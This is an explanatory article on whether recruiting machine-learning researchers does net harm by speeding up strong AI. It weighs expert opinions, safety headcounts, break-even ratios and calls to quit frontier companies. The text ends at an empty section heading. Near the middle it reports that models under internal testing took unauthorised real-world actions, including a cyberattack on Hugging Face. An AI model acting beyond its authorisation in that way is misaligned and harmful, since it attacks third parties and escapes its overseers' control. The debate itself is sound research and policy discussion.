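# Can Adding Machine Learning Researchers Do Net Harm by Speeding Up Strong AI?

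## The argument and what it depends on

In machine learning, programmers set the rules by which software learns from data, instead of writing out its behaviour step by step. Many people in the field expect it to lead to strong AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. Other writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. Some people who think strong AI could be very dangerous still encourage others to go into machine learning, hoping that more of the researchers who build it will take the danger seriously. Their critics worry that every recruit also speeds up the field. If strong AI is more dangerous the sooner it comes, this recruitment could leave the world worse off.

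On 8 September 2017, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that more people in machine learning jobs could be a net negative. The comment was a reply to *Ten new 80,000 Hours articles made for the effective altruist community*, a post by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and objected that one of the listed articles, "Thinking of learning Machine Learning? Read this first.", ignored this possibility. The commenter granted that 80,000 Hours would tend to send in people who cared more about the long term than the usual recruit does, but argued that if speeding up strong AI is itself harmful, the harm "could outweigh the benefit of the average researcher being more altruistic".

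A commenter disputed this in a reply, arguing that a longer wait leaves better hardware and bigger datasets ready to feed an uncontrolled jump in AI ability. (People now call a stock of computing power large enough for a new method to scale up at once a hardware overhang.) The commenter also argued that waiting gives rival countries and companies time to catch up and start a more dangerous race, and that one more AI researcher changes very little, while one more safety researcher changes a lot because that community is much smaller. Neither commenter gave any numbers, though much of the disagreement is about how large these effects are.

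### What 80,000 Hours advised in 2017

80,000 Hours publishes career guides and a podcast, and coaches people for free, to steer them into work that does a lot of good. In 2017 it called effective altruists its "key target audience". Effective altruists try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. The first item on that September list was the philosopher Toby Ord's case that humanity's long-term future matters more than anything else. A reader who came to machine learning by this route had probably thought about the dangers of AI before applying anywhere, which is why even the critic in the comments assumed that such readers would be more altruistic than average. Neither side offered evidence for this assumption.

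The article with the "Read this first" title was most likely *Machine Learning PhDs*, a career review published in June 2017 that 80,000 Hours credits to Richard Batty. Batty told readers with a quantitative background who wanted to do good that machine learning was one of the best doctorates they could choose. For those who agreed that AI was a top problem, the two main routes afterwards were technical safety research, which is work meant to keep AI systems under human control and acting as intended, and policy, where the doctorate would bring technical background and credibility. Batty also suggested applying the methods to problems such as early detection of sepsis, with earning to give (taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary) as a fallback. The median machine learning engineer already made about $150,000 a year.

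Batty's advice included working at the companies that were trying to build the most capable systems. It put internships at DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's research lab FAIR in the top tier, and recommended deep learning partly because the skill was valuable both to companies on the cutting edge and to people trying to make AI go well. That is a fair description of the skill, but it is also the problem, because the same training prepares a person for safety research and for capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply.

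Batty listed three downsides to the doctorate: the strain on mental health, the years of low pay, and the risk that the field would get crowded. The commenter was right that this list leaves out the effect of new researchers on the pace of AI, whether or not that effect is a reason to worry. Yet in the same article Batty warned that highly intelligent software at odds with human interests could have catastrophic consequences.

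### The premises

An entrant, in what follows, is a person who joins machine learning research because of some recruitment effort, such as a degree programme, career advice or a fellowship. The argument that recruiting entrants does net harm needs three claims:

1. Entrants bring forward the date at which strong AI arrives. (This is acceleration.)
2. An earlier arrival raises existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
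3. The good that entrants do, including anything they do to make AI safer, is smaller than the harm from the earlier arrival.

People who think recruitment does net harm believe that more researchers speed up the field, that faster progress raises the risk, and that this harm outweighs the good the recruits do. Others accept that faster progress is dangerous but think a recruit who cares about the future more than makes up for the lost time. A third camp denies that an earlier arrival raises the risk at all, and so sees no harm to weigh. Few people deny that more researchers make a field move faster, but they disagree about how much faster, which affects whether the good outweighs the harm. The 2017 reply combined two lines of defence. Its points about hardware and rivals concern the risk from delay, while its point about the small safety community would matter even if delay were good.

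A little algebra makes the dependence easier to see. Suppose one entrant brings strong AI forward by *a* days, that each day of earlier arrival adds *r* to the probability of an existential catastrophe, and that the entrant's own work takes *b* off that probability. The entrant does net harm when

*a* × *r* > *b*

If *r* is zero or negative, the third camp is right and the inequality never holds for anyone whose work does some good. If *r* is positive, a tiny *a* doesn't rule out net harm, because one person's contribution to safety is also tiny and the answer depends on which of two very small quantities is larger.

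The same comparison gives a break-even ratio for a programme that produces both kinds of researcher. This is the number of extra safety researchers needed per extra capabilities researcher for the programme to do neither net good nor net harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one safety researcher undoes the harm of ten capabilities researchers. The ratio is then one to ten, so a programme breaks even if one in eleven of its graduates goes into safety work and the rest go into capabilities.

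Both *a* and *b* are counterfactual effects, meaning the difference between what happens and what would have happened without the entrant or the programme. This difference can be much smaller than what the entrant visibly does, and crowding is one reason. Batty notes that many departments had record numbers of applications in 2017, and that about 700 students signed up for MIT's introductory machine learning course, so many that the staff set extra homework to thin them out. If a department has ten places and fifty good applicants, one more good applicant changes who gets a place but not the number of researchers. The acceleration is then only the difference between the recruit's work and the work of whoever lost the place. It could even be negative, if the recruit goes into safety and the other person would have gone into capabilities. But Batty also thought that industry money might open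 more places, and where places grow with the number of good applicants, a recruit is an extra researcher.

The argument is also much stronger if one accepts longtermism, the view that effects on people who will live in the far future deserve great weight. Batty thought AI could cut road deaths and make medical diagnosis cheaper and more accurate, and anyone who hastens strong AI presumably hastens such benefits. A person who cares mainly about people alive today might accept some extra risk to get them sooner. A longtermist has much less reason to, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, whereas a cure delayed by ten years would still help later generations. This is why most of the dispute is among people who already agree that existential risk matters most.

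### The eleven anonymous answers

Those people disagree about the rest. 80,000 Hours later asked 22 of them a related question, whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that advances AI capabilities. It picked the people it thought best informed and made sure that their views differed. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* publishes their answers in full, with only minor edits, as Expert 1 to Expert 11. The page is undated. One respondent cites attendance at a conference in 2021 and another mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the answers probably come from around 2022 or 2023, when the industry was much smaller than it is today.

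80,000 Hours gave two reasons for asking. Some safety work and some capabilities work are hard to separate, and many of the ways to learn enough to be useful in safety involve jobs that make AI more capable. Several respondents discussed the overlap. One noted that aligning a large language model, which means training it to behave as people intend, also makes it more useful, so it can count as capabilities work even though it does little to deepen the model's understanding of the world. Another thought the distinction so blurry in practice that it often should not guide decisions. If that is right, the break-even ratio is harder to apply than it looks, because someone first has to decide whether each graduate counts as a safety or a capabilities researcher.

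The answers range from the opinion that the harm of speeding up strong AI, while nobody knows how to control it, outweighs every side benefit a capabilities job might have, to the opinion that one engineer's share in that harm is usually small and not hard to outweigh. The respondent who holds the second opinion still agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal.

The eleven anonymous opinions are good evidence of which considerations informed people find important, and 80,000 Hours thought they reasonably represented the range of views among those it had asked. They don't reliably show how common each view is, because 80,000 Hours chose people for variety and half of them did not answer. All the respondents treat AI as a serious danger. Some see advantages in AI arriving sooner, but none argues that faster AI is good overall, so the case against the second premise has to come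 mainly from elsewhere. The question was also narrower than the one in the 2017 comment. It concerned people who already want to reduce the risk and are choosing a job, whereas a recruitment effort also brings in people who turn out not to care about it.

### How many people there are

The claim that one more safety researcher matters more than one more AI researcher depends on the relative size of the two groups. Nobody keeps a register of either group. The available counts measure different things and conflict on which group is growing faster.

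To estimate the number of researchers in machine learning as a whole, people usually resort to conference figures. One of the eleven experts put the number of authors at NeurIPS, among the field's largest conferences, at around 6,000 in 2021, which leaves out everyone who published only elsewhere or not at all. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracks authors across five parts of AI and finds strong growth from 2015 to a peak in 2023. Output does not seem to have fallen since, at least in computer vision. *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (Computer Vision Foundation, 2026) reports 16,092 submissions to the main conference, up 24% in a year and more than double the number five years before. Job advertisements give a far larger figure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US postings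 for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026, but this counts postings rather than people, and its definition includes jobs deploying AI systems as well as designing them.

Frontier companies, which train the most capable models of their time, matter more to the argument than the average conference author does. Their public headcounts include all staff, even lawyers and salespeople. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by 2025. Anthropic had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to a stock-market filing summarised in *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

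On the safety side, an organisation-by-organisation tally from September 2025 put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, or about 1,100 in all. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job's worth of work, so two half-time researchers make one.) The same compiler's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical group has grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

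These numbers are informed guesses, which the compiler made for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff and OpenAI 15, and leaves out academics who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with 10 people, put the group's true figure at about 18. Another reader noticed that the compiler's estimates for past years keep going up, and inferred that the present one may be 50 to 100% too low. The list also overcounts in places, since some of its policy institutes spend much of their time on other subjects. Still, even a doubled figure is small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March, roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and concluded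 that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Published papers suggest a much bigger community. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers accepted at the main AI conferences, counts 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. These figures imply that safety papers roughly doubled each year on average, while accepted papers overall grew by about a quarter a year. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) counts 20,690 authors across 6,442 papers, but fewer than half of those papers are purely about safety, and the count includes anyone who co-authored even one paper.

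Safety may be growing more slowly than capabilities research by headcount. One reader of the 2025 tally compared its 21% growth figure with the growth of OpenAI and of machine learning publishing, and guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year. Yet safety is gaining fast when measured by papers, most likely because most people who write safety papers work outside the dedicated organisations and spend only part of their time on the subject. Which count to use depends on what one thinks lowers existential risk. Someone who believes that only a narrow kind of work does so will count hundreds of people and think each newcomer to that work very valuable. Anyone who would include most of those 1,282 papers has to accept that the safety community is no longer so small and that the advantage of joining it has shrunk since 2017.

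Recruitment into safety has grown as well. Field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety through courses, fellowships, events and advice, now operates on a large scale compared with the community of 2017. One estimate puts the number of people finishing AI safety research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, about twice the tally of the whole field a year earlier. Anthropic alone added more than 4,300 employees in the 21 months to September 2026.

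## The case that more researchers do net harm

Some safety problems may take a fixed number of years no matter how many people work on them. If so, speeding up strong AI by a month loses time that extra safety researchers can't replace, and even a recruit who cares a great deal about the future can do more harm than good. People who think recruitment does net harm rely heavily on this argument.

### Years that more people cannot shorten

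Expert 3, one of the eleven people whose answers 80,000 Hours published, imagines a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without strong AI to study and 10 years with it. In the example, humanity has only 5 years after the invention of strong AI before somebody uses it to destroy everything. Expert 3 concludes that work on the problem had better start now, and that speeding up capabilities doesn't help.

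To see what acceleration costs here, suppose strong AI arrives *T* years from now and safety researchers work at a steady pace until then. By the time it arrives they will have solved *T*/20 of the problem, and in the five years afterwards they will solve another 5/10. They finish in time only if

*T*/20 + 5/10 ≥ 1

which means that strong AI has to be at least 10 years away. If it was due in exactly 10 years and new capabilities researchers brought it forward by one, the safety researchers would be 95% done when time ran out. They would get their faster years sooner, but they would get no more of them.

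Much depends on the five-year limit, because with ten years researchers could begin on the day strong AI arrived and still finish. Expert 3 expects the time to be short because humanity can't coordinate well enough to stop the most mistakenly optimistic developers from releasing a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) before anyone knows how to make one safe. A careful company can't extend the limit by waiting, because a less careful rival could still go ahead.

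The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses a different example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning strong AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those years in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 form four chunks that can also run in parallel, but each takes 25 years because its steps must be done in order. If strong AI is 26 years away, the long chunks can be finished with a year to spare. If a piece of research brings strong AI forward by two years, all four remain unfinished, even if that research also completed the other 900 years of work. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that research advancing both alignment and capabilities does good on net if it advances alignment more.

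Losing two years causes failure in this example because strong AI is due just after the work ends. If it were 50 years away, the researchers would succeed despite the loss, and if it were 10 years away, they would fail anyway. Nobody knows the date, so the harm depends on how likely strong AI is to arrive just after the work would have finished. Someone who sees a 3% chance of it arriving in the year after the 25 years of work would end should think that one year of acceleration adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of failure. If strong AI comes within five years, a problem with 25 years of unavoidable steps won't be solved in time with or without another recruit, so the argument has to rest on problems that take roughly as long as the time remaining.

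One reader objected that Soares's examples of serial work all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows what solving it would involve, even in principle, but that many engineers can help at the same time once somebody works that out. The disagreement is about how much theory alignment needs, and people who think current methods need only improvement have little reason to accept Soares's 25 years.

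Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. But a million AI researchers working in parallel would not help with steps that have to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how far such limits could slow progress after AI takes over research. In the severe case, they prevent an explosion of growth altogether. AI could also speed up the steps themselves, since each AI researcher might improve its judgement much faster than a human can. Serial limits would slow capabilities research too. One of Soares's readers argued that if building strong AI has its own chain of unavoidable steps, people who help only with the parallel part don't bring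 it much closer.

### What one researcher's results do to everyone else

A new researcher can also speed up the field by changing what other people do. Expert 5 thinks nobody has a plan for strong AI that doesn't end in the destruction of the world, and so finds it unacceptable to "burn the capabilities commons". Expert 5's examples include publishing capabilities advances, releasing models and source code, and drawing attention to the techniques behind a closed system. They also include producing results exciting enough to pull more people into the field and making AI companies look so profitable that others want to start one. Researchers gain prestige from doing these things, but leave everyone less time before strong AI arrives.

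Expert 6, who holds a milder view, describes two ways this works. Other people may do more research on whatever stands between today's systems and strong AI, or they may spend more on training large models. A made-up number shows how such effects could add up. If each researcher's public results bring in 0.2 of another researcher's work, and that work brings in 0.2 of its own size again, and so on, the total is

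1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25

times the researcher's own output. With 0.5 in place of 0.2 the total is 2. The true number is anyone's guess, and Expert 6 adds that some capabilities work may encourage others to take up alignment, which the sum leaves out. For an ordinary paper the number has probably fallen since 2017. Nolan reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and investors on that scale don't need a conference paper to tell them that AI might make money.

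Secrecy would remove much of this harm, so Expert 5 advises people to find a company that won't push the edge of capabilities or release its models and code, rather than to leave AI. Ideally the company would state clearly that its research will always be closed. Expert 3 makes a similar exception for strictly private capabilities research, provided the team understands the danger and can hold back an unsafe system, but few teams would qualify. Expert 3 expects that most teams promising to go private when it matters will already have published enough clues to defeat the purpose, perhaps because they can't hire the best people otherwise.

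A machine learning doctorate looks bad by this standard because doctoral students are supposed to publish. Expert 6 tells students not to worry, since the vast majority of their projects don't end up mattering much. That seems right for the typical student, but it also means that any harm comes from the few whose projects do matter.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell products. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and managers can move safety staff onto other work. If Ellen is right, a safety researcher at a frontier company may count on the harmful side of the break-even ratio. Few people who think more researchers do net harm go this far. Expert 9 strongly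 condemns capabilities work but thinks some much-criticised companies have teams that care about alignment and probably help. 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers.

### Differential technological development

The idea that the order of inventions matters is older than the debate about recruiting researchers. Bostrom (2002), a philosopher, argued in *Existential Risks* that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Too many independent powers could develop it, and a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanotechnology could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially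 any that make the others less hazardous, and called this differential technological development. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) restate the principle in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, comparing it with the use of cleaner energy technologies to curb climate change and extending it to artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. Their version requires someone to be able to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, discusses superintelligence in particular and sees the task as bringing a liberal society's institutions, including the market, into line with the principle. The principle favours recruitment programmes that supply safety research and disfavours those that mostly supply capabilities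 research.

Yet Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hurry. Bostrom argued that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that getting it early would help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Opponents of acceleration answer that delay would reduce the danger, because safety researchers can use the extra time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this argument in terms of step risk, which people run once in passing through a transition, and state risk, which builds up for as long as they stay in a situation. If AI is the largest step risk, another year of delay may be worthwhile even when nobody can delay the other dangerous technologies. The paper doesn't recommend waiting for centuries, because alignment research runs into diminishing returns, and the risk it removes each year eventually falls below the yearly risk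 that someone builds another dangerous technology first.

Expert 9 applies similar reasoning to a single career, arguing that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact because the choice both delays strong AI and speeds up alignment. The impact is exactly double only if the two effects are equal. Technical safety research has about 600 people, and the 2021 NeurIPS conference had about 6,000 authors. If a 1% change in the size of either group matters equally, one person's switch enlarges the safety group by 1/600 and shrinks the other by 1/6,000, so the total impact is 1.1 times that of the safety work alone.

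Expert 9 is thinking of exceptional people, who can produce a large part of the progress in machine learning by themselves, and for them the delay could count for much more. Either way, the bonus applies only to people who would otherwise have done capabilities research. Persuading a physicist to take up AI safety adds safety work but doesn't delay strong AI, and persuading one to take up capabilities research does harm by speeding it up.

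### Whether more speed means more danger

All this assumes that faster progress is more dangerous, which doesn't follow from the speed alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity (2026)* compares the time between important advances in deployed AI with the time that people need to assess each advance and respond. If the advances come faster than the responses, there is a mismatch, but existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may hold the system back until they do. Danger grows when capability rises faster than control:

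d*C*<sub>AI</sub>/d*t* > d*C*<sub>control</sub>/d*t*

A new researcher who speeds up capabilities and control equally doesn't change how fast the gap between them grows, and one who speeds up control more narrows it. Experts 3 and 9 think capabilities are advancing faster than control. Their view has support inside the industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

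An economic model gives another reason to expect speed to do harm. *Technology Speed Limits (2026)* models a technology as either good or bad, and researchers can turn a bad one good at a rate that falls as people use the technology on a larger scale. Waiting then helps in two ways, because people learn how dangerous the technology is and have time to fix it while it is small. The falling rate is an assumption, which frontier companies would dispute if more capable models make the fixing easier, as they hope. Studying a more advanced system can help. One of Soares's readers pointed out that researchers can mostly interpret the filters in large image-recognition networks but not those in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

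*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* reaches the opposite conclusion about science in general. In its model, large organisations have the latest technology and use it for defence, while small dangerous groups are *T* years behind. If technology grows by a fraction *g* each year, the defenders' advantage is proportional to (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>, which rises with *g*. With a lag of ten years, growth of 2% a year gives the defenders technology 1.22 times as good as the attackers', and growth of 4% gives 1.48 times. So in this model faster science makes people safer, even if AI lets small groups partly catch up.

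The danger that opponents of acceleration have in mind comes from the newest systems in the hands of the largest companies. An advantage over laggards doesn't protect against that danger, though it does work against a terrorist with last decade's biology. Nolan reports that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI have taken real-world actions that nobody authorised, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

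### The calls to refuse

Many people at AI companies now agree that speed is a risk. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research (Metz and Ghaffary 2026, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). They warned of "a real risk" that AI will progress faster than people can understand or control, but signing didn't commit anyone to stop work.

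Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and publicly warned that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing to get there first because they believed no one else would act responsibly. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that an attempt to "speedrun alignment" should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. Coxon also asked researchers at the AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

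Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group Pause AI US, is blunter. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) says that people who work for a frontier company because they hope to influence it should "wake up and quit". She thinks the advice to join made some sense when the companies were small, but that one idealist among a thousand employees will be changed more than the company. *The moral critic of the AI industry* (2025) reports that when the researcher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, while still thinking that technology like Anthropic's had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, Elmore wrote one word, "Sellout". Expert 7 is less strict, and thinks some capabilities research is worth doing for a large benefit of another kind, though people should be sceptical by default.

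The standard reply to all of them is that someone else will take the job. A reader told Ellen that the replacement would on average be less skilled and care less about safety. If the replacement is nearly as good, the person who refuses has delayed strong AI by almost nothing. Expert 9's point about rare talent counters this for a few people at most. Ellen answers that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would come to see the work as harmful and might begin to restrict it. Ellen would also rather have less talented people in the jobs, which makes sense for someone who wants the companies to go slower.

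Elmore accepts more of the objection. When a reader asked what would happen if effective altruists all left the frontier companies at once, she said almost nothing would change there, so she can't rest much of her case on acceleration. The harm she cares about is that people who work for these companies, want to work for them, or have friends there hold back from speaking publicly about the danger. That makes *b* negative in the inequality *a* × *r* > *b*, so joining does harm even if the recruit doesn't bring strong AI forward at all.

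A pledge could make refusal more effective. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race (2026)* proposes that researchers promise to stop capabilities work for some months if enough of their peers at all the frontier companies promise the same. Nobody would have to leave alone, and a company couldn't easily replace everyone at once. At least one Anthropic employee who works on capabilities might sign. In a discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance*, the employee described the acceleration as a downside of the job, though one that Anthropic's greater influence probably outweighs. The employee would probably quit if many people at rival companies felt the same way, but doesn't believe that they do.

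## The case that altruistic entrants outweigh the acceleration

Many people who think faster AI is dangerous still want others who worry about it to join the field. They believe one more person hardly speeds up capabilities research, because thousands of well-paid people already do it, but could make a real difference to safety. In the inequality *a* × *r* > *b*, they accept that *r* is positive but think *a* is far too small for the inequality to hold.

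### A large field and a small one

Expert 8, one of the people who answered 80,000 Hours, estimated that one more researcher would have increased the number of NeurIPS authors in 2021 by 1/6,000. Companies were already putting billions of dollars into capabilities, and Expert 8 expected them to put in more whatever a few idealists did. Expert 8 thought that someone who learned from other parts of machine learning, perhaps led a new area of safety research and gained a say in companies' decisions would probably help safety by much more than 1/6,000. Expert 8 pointed out that the argument doesn't cover large companies or funders.

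High pay makes the effect smaller still, because a company that loses one applicant can easily hire another. But the argument also needs the comparison with safety. Suppose that 1% more people gives a field the same push whether the field is large or small, which is a simple way to allow for diminishing returns. Then one newcomer to safety makes up for

(*N*<sub>cap</sub> / *N*<sub>safe</sub>) × *w*

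newcomers to capabilities. The two *N*s are the numbers of researchers in each field, and *w* is the good that a 1% push to safety does, divided by the harm that a 1% push to capabilities does. With the 300 technical safety researchers that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates for 2022, and the 6,000 NeurIPS authors on the other side, the formula gives 20 × *w*.

*w* can't be estimated by counting researchers. If it is 1/20, a newcomer to safety offsets only one newcomer to capabilities, and the advantage of the small field disappears. If Soares is right about long chains of serial work, *w* is low. Expert 1, who thinks junior jobs at AI companies are often worth taking, says this advice would probably change if a month of capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good.

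### The ratios from MATS

The people who run MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, have had to guess at this trade-off because critics accuse such programmes of feeding capabilities research. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026. Ryan Kidd, now its co-executive director, wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) that one more median fellow working on safety is worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. Kidd argued that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research has more easy discoveries left. At the lower figure, one extra safety researcher makes up for five people who go into capabilities, and Kidd thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even that many.

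The reason about image generation is weaker than it looks because it describes the median capabilities researcher. MATS picks people for their technical skill, and a fellow who gives up on safety may well go to a frontier company, where the work matters more. Kidd also argued that the fellowship adds few people to AI research, since the median fellow was already a technical master's or doctoral student and most would have worked in AI anyway. That is a good reason to think *a* is small, but most applicants heard of MATS through AI safety and effective altruism circles, so some of them would presumably have found their way into safety without it, which makes *b* smaller too.

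The question came up again in 2026 in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. One reader worried that field-building programmes supply capabilities research with staff. Another replied with a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then falls from 10:1 to 7:1. With those starting numbers, it falls whenever more than one recruit in eleven goes into safety.

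A better ratio doesn't guarantee a lower risk, however. Capabilities research in the example has still grown by 5%, and if 500 extra people can't speed up work on the remaining safety problems, strong AI arrives sooner without anyone being better prepared for it.

A third commenter puts the break-even ratio "closer to 1:100", or one new safety researcher for every 100 in capabilities, and adds that 1 to 10 "isn't crazy". The commenter calls MATS fellows "our alumni", so presumably works at MATS, and reports that eight of them hold safety jobs for every one in capabilities, far above any of these ratios.

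The commenter doesn't explain why the figure is so much higher than in 2023, but growth might be part of the reason. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd wrote that frontier companies had been growing two- to threefold a year while the number of working safety researchers grew only 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply the ratio between the two groups by 4 to 14, raising it from between 5 and 10 to between 20 and 140. But company headcounts include many people who don't do research, and counting papers instead would lower the ratio, because safety papers have multiplied faster than machine learning papers as a whole.

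All these figures are judgements, because nobody has measured how much safety one researcher produces, let alone how much risk that removes. Kidd admits to a conflict of interest in arguing for more field-building, and also has a professional reason to think that the fellowship does good.

Since 2017 the safety field has also become harder to enter. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. One more good applicant now mostly takes a place from someone almost as good. Kidd thinks the shortage is in training programmes and in people who can found organisations. If so, the old claim that one more safety person changes a lot applies more to someone who can mentor ten others than to the next applicant.

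### Skills, norms and a voice inside companies

Several of the experts think a recruit can do a lot of good before starting safety research, or without ever doing it. Expert 1 considers AI companies a great place to learn, and thinks the skills people gain there early in their careers probably do more good than their junior capabilities work does harm. Expert 1 thinks this holds even on many views that treat capabilities work as quite harmful, and advises people to ask about the company's safety team before settling for a pure capabilities role. The exceptions are jobs such as raising money for an AI company or publicising its results, which can speed up the whole field and teach little that a safety organisation could use.

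Expert 2 also thinks some altruists should work on safety ideas closely tied to capabilities, rather than all sticking to the purest safety topics. One such idea is amplification, in which people work with AI assistants on tasks too hard for them alone, then train a stronger AI on the results. Expert 2 believes a complete solution needs this kind of work, but isn't highly confident.

Expert 8 would spread people who worry about AI risk widely across machine learning. A few years earlier, many people in AI safety considered research on the internal workings of existing models marginal, but by the time of the survey many thought it a valuable bet. Expert 8 expects the same to happen to subjects that now look like capabilities research, such as security or systems that keep learning after release. Other fields will also have to adopt whatever safety researchers discover, which is easier if some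 people in those fields already care about safety. Expert 8 thinks much of the good safety researchers do comes from their influence on colleagues and organisations rather than their results.

Expert 10 thinks the influence comes from ordinary employees, who "are part of the 'conscience' of an organization". The expert suggests they spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, because managers listen to criticism from high performers, and use the rest to ask questions and object. The expert also advises them to stay financially and psychologically free to leave.

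Expert 11 gives the most precise condition. In this expert's view, existential risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build strong AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith, and agree on rules that stop smaller companies from doing something rash. A capabilities job at a large company is therefore worth taking if the employee can, without deception, lower by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it after getting strong AI first. A 0.1% reduction might be too small to justify the job, and a 10% reduction is more than enough. But an employee who has an insight that would bring strong AI six months closer should probably keep it secret. Expert 11 also thinks people who can't tell whether they are improving relations between companies should stay out of capabilities research altogether.

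That last condition would exclude most people, since hardly anyone could detect a 1% change in how much one company distrusts another. The benefit also seems to depend heavily on the person. A sociable senior researcher whom several companies trust might meet the condition, but a new graduate writing training code almost certainly would not.

An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has put a number on this kind of doubt. In an online discussion about the morality of such jobs, the employee wrote that the work reduces existential risk on balance, but that there was around a 25% chance of its being a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. (The employee also thought capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.) Suppose the work does an amount of good *G* if the employee is right and an amount of harm *H* if not. It does good on average when

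0.75 × *G* > 0.25 × *H*

so the harm has to be less than three times the good. Someone who thinks that speeding up strong AI could be catastrophic, while the benefit is a modest improvement in one company's behaviour, could accept the 25% and still turn down the job.

Working at these companies can also change what people believe. Expert 1 has noticed that staff at capabilities companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and guesses that wishful reasoning and conformity explain much of this. Expert 4, who sees considerations of similar size on both sides, imagines someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, comes to admire the systems and eventually calls the risk overblown, without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Expert 4 would recommend taking a capabilities job to build skills only to people who keep friends who worry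 about AI and continue reading about the danger. Someone whose beliefs change in this way does less of the good they intended while becoming a better capabilities researcher, so *b* shrinks over their career as *a* rises.

Some people doubt that recent recruits cared much to begin with. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic claimed that half of recent MATS participants couldn't really explain, by the end of the fellowship, why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that this was incorrect and that technical ability had risen with every cohort. He agreed, though, that more mentors now look mainly for research skill, and that today's fellows probably spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than fellows did three years earlier. Neither offered a survey of what fellows believe. A fellow can do useful safety experiments without thinking much about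 extinction, but is then less likely to turn down a better-paid capabilities job later, or to object to anything after taking one.

### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

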